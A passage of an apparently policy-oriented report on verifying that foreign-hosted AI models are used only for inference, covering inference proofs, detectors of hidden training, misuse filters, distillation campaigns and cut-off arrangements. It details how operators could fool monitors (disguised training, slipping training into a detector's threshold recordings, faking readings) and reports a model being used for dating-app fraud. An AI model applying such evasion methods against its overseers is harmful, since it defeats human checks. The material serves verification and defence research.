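| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, or about 2.6 a second | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 a second | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in passages of 1,024 | Yes |

Proving 3,000 sampled requests with zkLLM would occupy 28 GPUs for a day. FlashProve could prove 3,000 passages on one GPU in under eight hours. Sable would need about three days for longer requests of 4,096 tokens and would cost roughly $190 in total. Proving every request would still be too expensive, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference.

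Sable in its present form is unsuitable for closed models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and an inspector who requested 3,000 a day would have that many within a week. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only the single token that follows each passage. An optional check covers every token by a looser standard, but it does not verify random choices between words, and it accepts an answer that the operator has cut short. These criticisms come from the maker of a competing system.

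FlashProve's commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 passages a batch and 3,000 passages a day, it would last about 15 years. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes the limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 32 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

These systems prove calculations with whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally use rounded decimals. The developer therefore has to offer customers a whole-number version of its model, or the proof will be about a different model from the one they use. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A developer may object more strongly to making its model's architecture public,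 which proofs of this kind usually require.

A proof that one answer is genuine does not show what else the chips were doing, so an inspector would still need taps and resource accounting. Researchers are also developing proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving each 512-token check took 16 to 131 seconds on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights, excluding the time to commit to the weights. An operator allowed a limited round of fine-tuning could use such proofs to show that it carried out that round as declared, but not that it did no other training.

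## Can training be told from inference by measurements taken outside the chip?

Inspectors can look for undeclared training by measuring the physical effects of computation, mainly the data that servers exchange and the electricity that chips use. They can do this without seeing the prompts or the weights, even when confidential computing has disabled a GPU's own detailed performance measurements.

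### How training differs from inference

Training repeats three steps, and inference needs only the first, the forward pass. In the toy model that estimates flat prices, the forward pass computes the estimate of 130. The backward pass then uses the error of 10 to work out how far to change each weight, and the update makes the changes.

In a large language model, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. The weight update that follows mostly moves data in and out of memory, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle, so the chip briefly draws less current.

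Training on many chips also requires far more communication between them than inference does. Large training runs use many copies of the model, each trained on different data. After every cycle, the copies exchange and average the changes calculated for each weight, so that they stay identical. Copies that answer customers don't need to communicate with one another.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much server traffic training and inference produce for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes to the weights fills 1.34 terabytes. A training server that sends and receives a set every 10 seconds handles about 270 gigabytes a second. An inference server with 72 GPUs that each produce 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 1.4 megabytes of text a second. By these rough estimates,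 training needs almost 200,000 times as much traffic.

### Limits on the links between servers

Inspectors can use this difference without reading any of the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into pods of dozens or a few hundred chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Each pod could serve customers normally, but the pods could not efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could probably install such limits in less than a year.

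A link limit also avoids a weakness of resource accounting. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may perform 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could hide other work in the difference. A slow link obstructs a large training run even if the operator's declarations are incomplete.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea under the supervision of MIRI, the research institute that published the draft on audit rooms. They used two servers with two A100 GPUs each, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet cable. When they trained two language models across both servers, the traffic between the servers averaged 2–3 gigabytes a second. Text inference produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second, close to their proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second.

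They conclude that this cap would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they do not report a measured slowdown, and their figure of 100 times is only an example. Their other measurements allow a rough estimate. One training run moved more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which takes about 83 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second and 116 days at 1 megabyte a second, or about 2,000 times as long. The cap would not slow text inference.

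The cap is less effective against training methods designed for slow networks. With one such method, DiLoCo, the two servers each train alone for 500 cycles before exchanging results. This reduced the total traffic to about 100 gigabytes, which could pass through the capped link in 28 hours, about 20 times as long as the ordinary run took. A determined operator might accept that delay. Without a cap, the monitor still detected DiLoCo easily, because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes a second. Later methods may need even less traffic.

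Loading a model onto the servers also exceeds the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the inspector trusts, which would check that they belong to an approved model. A foreign developer would probably welcome this check, since it would also show whether the operator was loading an altered copy.

The prototype is not secure, because it runs as software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily fake the readings. They mention another prototype, built by the hardware company Amodo Design, that limits traffic with separate network processors, which would be harder to tamper with.

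For a national site, the bigger problem is that a link limit does not stop training inside a pod. A site with a few hundred chips might be a single pod, and one server with eight GPUs can fine-tune a small model. The limit is therefore more useful for preventing a host from building a new leading model than for enforcing a ban on fine-tuning.

### Measuring the current of one GPU

To find training inside a pod, inspectors have to measure the chips themselves. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 open-weight models and of 25 other activities, such as sorting numbers or idling. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work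 with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but the classifier was still right about 95% of the time with 38,000 a second. A slower meter is cheaper and may also reveal less about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, so a developer would want the meter to record as little detail as possible and to report only whether the chip is training or running inference.

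Accuracy fell when the training was disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and tested each with a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the fourth. A second test, for the drop in current during the update, raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That might deter a company racing to build a new model, but it is unlikely to deter a host that wants to fine-tune an existing one once.

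The inference recordings contain only the processing of prompts, without the token-by-token generation of answers that would follow in a normal commercial service. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the classifier would mistake a busy chatbot for training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested nine types of GPU. It took readings once a second from the GPU's built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, rather than from an outside probe. Its classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 43–87% of the training under the hardest disguises, which were devised with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When disguised training ran across several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6%, because the communication between the chips provided further clues.

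The inspector receives the counter readings through software that the operator controls, so the operator could send invented readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need a protected path from the chip to the inspector, signed readings and a way to check the monitoring software. A host could use the counters to monitor customers who rent its machines, but a foreign developer could not rely on them to monitor the host.

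Even with 98% accuracy, the classifier would also raise many false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training, which would mean almost 90 false alarms a day for a GPU that never trained. These errors would probably cluster around particular jobs, which inspectors could learn to recognise, but inspectors would still have many alarms to investigate.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

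Both classifiers learned from examples of training, and both did worst on disguised training that didn't resemble those examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests recording permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code and record the chips' behaviour while watching the operator run its usual jobs. Afterwards they would look for behaviour that differed from the recordings.

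Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November with one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings of its supply current. The declared work was processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The detector learned only from recordings of this work, with no examples of training. It scores how unusual each five-second window of current looks and flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that about 95% of their windows fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when three of five successive windows, which start one second apart, are flagged.

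On the test day, Kimpson hid training in the declared inference, in episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector found all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work without training, it raised one false alarm.

The low number of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for only about 28 minutes. The detector raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test cannot exclude a true rate of up to about 6 an hour. At a site with 256 busy GPUs, that would be around 1,600 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples of training on the same GPU. It too found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the same 28 minutes.

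The model had only 168 million weights, about 1/16,000 as many as Kimi K3. It ran on a single GPU, whereas large models run on many GPUs that affect one another's timing. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the one that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to detect. Even so, the study shows that classifiers trained elsewhere can fail. Of the two published by Gargiulo and Kulp that Kimpson tried, one flagged every window of prompt processing as training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised training runs.

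### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector's performance depends on its reference recordings, both those it learned from and those that set its threshold. In one test, Kimpson let it learn only from recordings of answer generation, but set the threshold with recordings of both generation and idling. Idling received high scores because it was very different from generation, and this raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training too. The detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought that everything was fine.

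A control test exposes this fault. The inspector runs some training on purpose and checks whether the detector notices. The working detector flagged 100% of the windows of known training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But the same control does not expose every fault:

| Fault in the reference | Effect | What the inspector would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A declared job is missing from both sets of recordings | Almost constant alarms while that job runs | The alarms |
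| Idling is in the threshold recordings, but the detector did not learn from it | Misses all 188 episodes | Known training sets off no alarm |
| Training is in the threshold recordings | Misses the best-disguised training | Nothing, if the control is ordinary training, which still sets off the alarm |
| Training is in the recordings the detector learned from | Misses similar training | Known training of the same kind sets off no alarm |

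A very small amount of training in the recordings used to set the detector's threshold can be enough to hide a training run. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 windows of declared work, the detector no longer found the best-disguised run. A control can expose this only if it resembles permitted work as closely as the hidden training does. Inspectors also need to supervise the recording so that the operator cannot train during it.

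With a hosted model, the developer's staff could run the declared jobs on site while the host's staff watched. One visit would not be enough, because a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the answer generation recorded on other days. The inspectors would also have to return after any major change to the model or its software, which could burden both sides if the developer updated the model every month.

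### How much work can an energy meter rule out?

Resource accounting requires an inspector to work out how much computation the chips did. This is hard to calculate from an electricity meter because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator influences.

Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours, depending on how the operator runs it. The operator could run it with 100 and use the other 50 for training. The meter would show 150, which is also plausible for the declared job alone.

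Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because an A100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers as with the 16-bit numbers that AI models often use. The worst case assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible on a real machine. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41% of the chip's capacity, equivalent to the full output of about 105 GPUs at a 256-GPU site.

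The limit fell sharply, to 0.059, when the inspector could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator faced other restrictions. At the same site, this would leave the equivalent of 15 GPUs unaccounted for, which is too few to train a leading model but enough to fine-tune a small one. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, so the inspector would also need to verify that work by recomputing it.

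### The power of a whole site

Metering every GPU would require a lot of equipment, all of which inspectors would have to protect from tampering. One meter on a site's main supply would be much simpler. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. Their power use falls during each exchange, typically by about 30%, so the whole site's power use has a regular rhythm that inference normally lacks.

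*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates how a meter could find this rhythm. Its program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in every piece, and looks for one that remains strong throughout. It allows the rhythm's speed to change gradually, because real training slows down and speeds up as chips overheat or network links become congested.

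In the simulation it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading covers about one whole cycle, so the highs and lows cancel out and the detection rate falls to 32%.

The most effective disguise hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but longer observation detects more. Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings using a test similar to the growing stake in the monitor for stolen weights. After a day, this test had detected 87% of the runs that used the disguise, with a designed false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment with a model of 30 million weights, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, but nobody knows whether the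 increase would be similar for a large model.

No one has tested the method in a real data centre, partly because companies keep their power records secret. Inference can also have a regular rhythm, for example when a group of servers only processes prompts or works through a large batch of documents, so an inspector could wrongly accuse a compliant operator of training. Batteries that smooth a site's power use could hide the rhythm from a meter outside the building, and operators may install them to help the electricity grid. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

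For an inference-only rule, a bigger problem than any of these is that the method looks for one dominant training run. The program was set to ignore the four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs at the simulated honest site, which together accounted for about a tenth of the site's peak power. The method could therefore reveal that a host had devoted its data centre to training a new model, but not that it was fine-tuning a foreign model on a few servers.

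### Reinforcement learning

All these methods look for training at the site, but an inference-only site can support training elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computation.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a company could therefore produce the attempts in monitored data centres and calculate the updates elsewhere. The author guesses, without measurements, that hidden sites with about 5% of the company's chips might be enough for the updates, and concludes that existing prototypes for verifying inference would hardly slow such training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also name reinforcement learning as a gap in link limits, but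 leave the analysis to later work.

Both sides of a hosting agreement could face this problem. Suppose a developer's model in Mumbai answers thousands of legal questions at night, when customers are asleep, and the developer trains its next model in California on the scored answers. A probe measuring the Mumbai servers' electric current would correctly show inference. If the questions came from customers' prompts, Indian data would have helped train a foreign model.

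The exporter has the opposite worry, that a local operator could use imported chips to generate attempts for training a domestic model at another site. The imported chips would do only inference but would help train a rival to the exporter's own models.

The forum post lists three stricter checks, any one of which the author expects would make this impractical with today's training methods:

- the inspectors account for more than 95% of the chips' computation;
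- they wipe the chips' memory every few minutes;
- they recompute outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic can carry hidden data.

None of these methods is ready for use. The best result from energy measurement leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained, just short of the first target. Wiping the memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, so doing it every few minutes would leave no time for serving customers. Exact recomputation might meet the third target, but its cross-chip version has so far run only on a small model. The author was originally unsure whether such checks could be ready quickly, but later became more optimistic.

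Even these checks would not help if the operator declared the job honestly, since the training would happen after the answers had left the site, as with distillation.

### Writing a rule that inspectors can check

"Inference only" describes a type of computation. The host and the exporter mainly care about what the computation is for, so each would be better off with a rule that specifies its purpose.

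The host could bar the developer from using any prompt, answer or rating of an answer from the site to develop a model, in the country or abroad, without the customer's consent. It could enforce this by looking for prompts and answers in messages to the developer, without having to distinguish training from inference. It would still have to trust the developer with any data it allowed out.

The exporter could restrict the operator to jobs and models on an agreed list, and allow it to supply answers only to registered customers for their own use. Kimpson recommends a closed list because the detector's alarm shows only that a chip is doing something undeclared. The alarm was on more than 99% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the detector also flagged a run that calculated updates to a model and then discarded them. The two sides could dispute whether such a run broke a rule against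 training, but it would breach a closed list because nobody had declared it.

A closed list is easiest to manage on machines reserved for one foreign model. A cloud company that rents chips to hundreds of customers would have to declare and record many kinds of work. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows as the list gets longer. The parties could apply the list only to the reserved machines and use link limits to stop the rest of the data centre from joining a large training run.

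The exporter also has to decide how much fine-tuning it can tolerate. If it bans all fine-tuning, power measurements will not be accurate enough to prove compliance, so it would have to rely mainly on protected hardware that releases the weights only to a program with no training function. If it allows a limited amount, as the 2025 rule did with its 25 percent cap, the limit should exceed the amount of work the measurements could miss.

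Finally, the agreement should say what happens after an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not by itself prove a breach. The operator may have made a mistake or installed an urgent update. Inspectors could not visit a site with hundreds of GPUs for every alarm, so they might begin by recomputing the records from the minutes in question.

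## How can misuse be limited if the developer may not read the prompts?

A data centre can run only the agreed model, for registered customers, and still help one of them break into a bank. Developers usually find misuse by examining requests, but a host that wants confidentiality forbids exactly that. Developers and their governments worry mainly about:

- military or hacking work that the developer's terms or export law prohibit;
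- service to barred customers, for example through another company's account;
- removal of the model's safeguards;
- distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers.

Protected hardware can stop an operator from fine-tuning the safeguards away, but the other kinds of misuse can happen through ordinary requests.

### What developers learn from requests

A single request often looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude in April 2026 to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, while telling users that everyone there was human. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, so a filter that checked one conversation at a time could not detect the fraud.

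Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a similar reason for keeping Fable 5 requests for 30 days: the company has to compare them over time and across accounts. To meet customers' objections, Anthropic has designed a system meant to combine this monitoring with the privacy of zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will not retain their requests. OpenAI is testing software that looks for misuse across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the software would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. A host would want to review the software behind either system before relying on it.

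Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters and may store requests in order to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Hosts have good reason to worry about what monitoring reveals. In 2026 Anthropic found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that a probable Chinese army user had asked about a person whom hundreds of cameras had tracked in Chengdu, and that other requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic expects AI companies to keep gaining information about threats that even governments lack, and it shares some findings with authorities. A foreign defence ministry could reasonably conclude that monitoring for misuse also produces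 intelligence.

US developers have a legal reason to watch the answers too. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer can be an export that needs a licence, for example if it contains details of a missile guidance system. The developer is probably the exporter, even if the user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers, and every model produced information that US arms-export rules would probably control. The argument covers closed models that the developer runs, so responsibility would be less clear if an Indian company ran the model.

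### Evidence of large-scale distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese companies, and it counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July.

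The companies generally got access through resellers, which opened accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys. The traffic per account varied enormously, as a calculation from the figures in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) shows:

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges a day | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
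| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | About 77,000 | About 280 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, over ten days | 5,380 | About 30,000 | About 6 |

A limit on each account could have slowed Alibaba, but many office workers send more than six requests a day.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

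Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

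Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, so developers had to rely on contracts and on blocking accounts. In a locally run data centre, a distiller may not need an account, because the operator can save any answers that the enclave does not encrypt. Customers could also sell the answers they receive, and Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought conversation logs from legitimate accounts.

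### Filters that report only counts

The developer could use several other measures instead of reading prompts. Each gives different information to different people:

| Measure | What the developer learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inside protected hardware | How many requests it flagged for each customer | The operator may see the same counts |
| Review by a cleared local body | Whether the body found misuse | The reviewers read flagged requests |
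| Identity checks | That a customer is eligible, or its name | The operator learns who the customer is and who owns it |
| Volume limits | How much each account uses | The operator learns the same |
| Hardware that runs only approved models | Which approved model is running, if the hardware reports it | Whoever approves models learns what the host wants to run |
| Permission for each request | When and how often each customer uses the model | Nobody else needs to learn anything |

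A filter can run in the same enclave as the model and read every request there. Suppose a site handles a million requests a day, of which 100 come from a customer planning a cyberattack. The filter catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. More than nine in ten flags are false, so the developer can learn very little from the total number of flags.

Counting flags per customer is more useful. A customer that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would have about one false flag, while the attacker would have about 90. But if the attacker spread the work over 100 accounts, each would have only about one extra flag, which would look like a chance false flag.

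The host might fear that the developer will use the filter to search for something else, such as prompts about a public contract that an American company wants to win. If the filter is a model with secret weights, inspectors can't read its rules and can only test what it flags. But they can limit what it sends out. A daily number from 0 to 255 for each of 1,000 customers takes 1,000 bytes, enough to smuggle out about half a page of text. If the filter is allowed to report only "normal" or "high" for each customer, it can send 125 bytes, or about 20 words.

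When a count is high, someone may have to read the requests behind it. A local body with security clearance could do this and give the developer only its verdict. The developer would find that verdict hard to trust if the suspect was the host's own army. The body could also abuse its access to read the requests of journalists or opposition politicians. The parties could reduce both risks by letting reviewers open only flagged requests, logging each access, and including a cleared local employee of the developer among them. There is apparently no public example of such a body for a closed model.

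### Identity checks and volume limits

An attacker can spread its requests over 100 accounts only if it can open that many. US cloud companies can check who their customers are, record how much each one uses and cut off access, which IFP considers an advantage over selling chips outright. A 2024 US proposal to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities had not come into force when IFP wrote.

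A local operator may be better at these checks than a foreign developer, because it can use national identity records and company registers. It could certify to the developer that a customer is eligible without revealing the customer's name. The developer would then have to give the operator its own list of banned companies to check customers against.

An identity check at sign-up does not show who uses the account later. Anthropic found one account that had served more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filter did not block it, because the same knowledge could help weaken a virus or make it more harmful. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that filters cannot reliably recognise intent in such work, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities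 only to trusted users. Anthropic also wants to retain some data, so identity checks would not fully satisfy it.

Volume limits depend on identity checks, because a distiller can spread requests across many accounts. If each account may make 1,000 requests a day, collecting a million answers takes almost three years with one account but ten days with 100. The limit may have to be low, since Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the distillation campaigns collected. A bank that uses the model to check every payment would then need an exception.

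The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise developers to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A host should forbid this in its contract and require an open refusal instead. Otherwise a hospital that the developer wrongly suspected could get worse answers without knowing it. The altered answers might also fail recomputation, and the operator could get the blame.

### Hardware that runs only approved models

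Under the proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the second processor beside each AI chip could check the hash of a model's weights against an approved list and block any model not on it. This would prevent an operator from running a version retrained to remove its safeguards. The check would not require sending prompts to the developer, but it would not stop anyone from misusing the approved model through ordinary requests.

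Aarne and Petrie note that a cheater may need to compromise only a few chips to break rules on using or fine-tuning a model, but breaking rules on developing one would take many. Hardware rules are therefore weaker against misuse by a small group than against a large secret training project.

Whoever controls the approved list also gains power over the host. An exporter could refuse to approve a Chinese or Indian competitor's model. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could restrict another's chips by exploiting hidden flaws in the mechanism that issues operating licences. For international agreements, they consider requiring consensus or a supermajority among the approvers to change the rules, with a baseline set as a fallback. A host could ask for a baseline that always lets it run its own models, though all of this is still a proposal.

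### A permission for every answer

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a model that anyone may download but that works properly only with the owner's permission. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". An ideal version would work as follows:

1. The user's software computes a hash of the prompt and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to turn the hash into a permission, which it sends back.
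3. The user's own machine runs the model on the prompt and the permission together.
4. If the permission is valid, the answer is almost as good as the original model's. If it is missing or forged, the answer is much worse.

The owner can count requests and turn away barred customers without seeing any prompts. But it cannot tell from a hash whether a request is dangerous, so it would have to ask for the prompt.

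The check also has to be inseparable from the model. If the program checks for permission and then runs the original weights, anyone who holds the file can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that a secure version is possible if a theoretical method of scrambling programs works for the model, but nobody can yet apply that method to a large language model.

Even a perfect check would not prevent distillation. Cheng and colleagues show that an attacker can train a copy with an average squared error of at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, from

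*C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*²

permitted answers. Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of models to which the original belongs, and *C* is a constant. Halving the tolerated error raises the number fourfold. The result assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting model, and it gives no practical figure for a language model. It does show why the owner would have to cap the number of permissions.

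OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues have built, relies on detecting violations after they happen. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to secret test questions, and can later ask them to recognise an unauthorised copy. Financial penalties, such as the loss of a deposit, are meant to deter cheating. They might deter a company that sells the model openly, but a state that used it in secret would not let the owner ask the questions.

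### Who can switch the model off?

In foreign-run hosting, a developer that discovers serious misuse can usually stop the model remotely with ease. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud companies typically keep administration tools that can shut a service down, even when their staff cannot see its data. IFP recommends confidential computing partly because American companies would keep control over supplying capacity. It also warns that countries may keep American products out of critical operations if they fear someone will use their dependence against them. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 almost certainly strengthened that fear.

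A cut-off is less useful against theft. A thief who has the unencrypted weights can run them on machines that don't need the developer's permission. The developer can switch off only deployments that still need it, so an honest host might lose its service while the thief keeps running the model. A cut-off helps if the developer notices the attempt before the thief has finished copying the weights.

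One compromise is an expiring licence with a notice period. The developer could issue a licence that lasts 90 days and renew it every 30. If it stopped renewing, the host would have 60 to 90 days to move to another model. The enclave would need a clock that the operator could not turn back. Anyone misusing the model could also continue for those 60 to 90 days, so the developer would want the right to block individual customers immediately. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar arrangement for hardware rules, with updates that expire and extensions when the parties disagree.

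Under **joint control of keys**, the developer, the host and an outside institution would each hold a share of the key to the weights, and any two shares could rebuild it. For example, if the key is 7, the developer could pick the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and use three points on it as the shares: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which gives the key at *x* = 0, but one point alone is compatible with any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic. The developer could not stop the service alone, because the other two could restart the machines. But those two could also rebuild the key outside the enclave and take the weights. The developer would have to trust both to send their shares only to an enclave that had proved it was running the approved program.

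The developer could also promise the host a **guaranteed older version**, with a key on site that needs no renewal. Because the developer could never withdraw this version, it would probably choose one whose misuse it could tolerate. The host would keep a working service, but security fixes might stop. An air-gapped closed model comes close to this arrangement, unless its licence expires. A host can also keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, which requires no promise from anyone.

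Finally, a **neutral decision-maker**, such as an arbitration panel, could judge whether misuse justified cutting off the service. In an emergency, the developer could suspend the service for 72 hours. It would then resume automatically unless the panel agreed to a longer suspension.

| Compromise | How the developer or its government could abuse it | How the host could abuse it | Does it exist? |
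|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Threaten not to renew during a trade dispute | Continue the misuse until the licence ends | Common in business software; apparently no public example with such notice for a closed model hosted abroad |
| Joint control of keys | Persuade the outside institution to help stop the service | Persuade it to help keep a misused model running, or to release the weights | Companies split other keys this way; only an idea for hosted models |
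| Guaranteed older version | Choose a version too weak to be useful | Misuse that version indefinitely | Open-weight substitutes exist; a guaranteed closed version seems to be only an idea |
| Neutral decision-maker | Declare one emergency after another | Delay the panel by withholding evidence | Commercial arbitration is common; a panel that controls a model's cut-off is only an idea |

The developer's government could still order the company not to renew a licence, use its key share or send updates. A host should therefore check what happens if the developer does nothing. A model with an expiring licence eventually stops, but an older version with its own key keeps working. Shared keys also keep the model working if the outside institution is beyond that government's reach. The developer's government may refuse an export licence for any arrangement it cannot stop.
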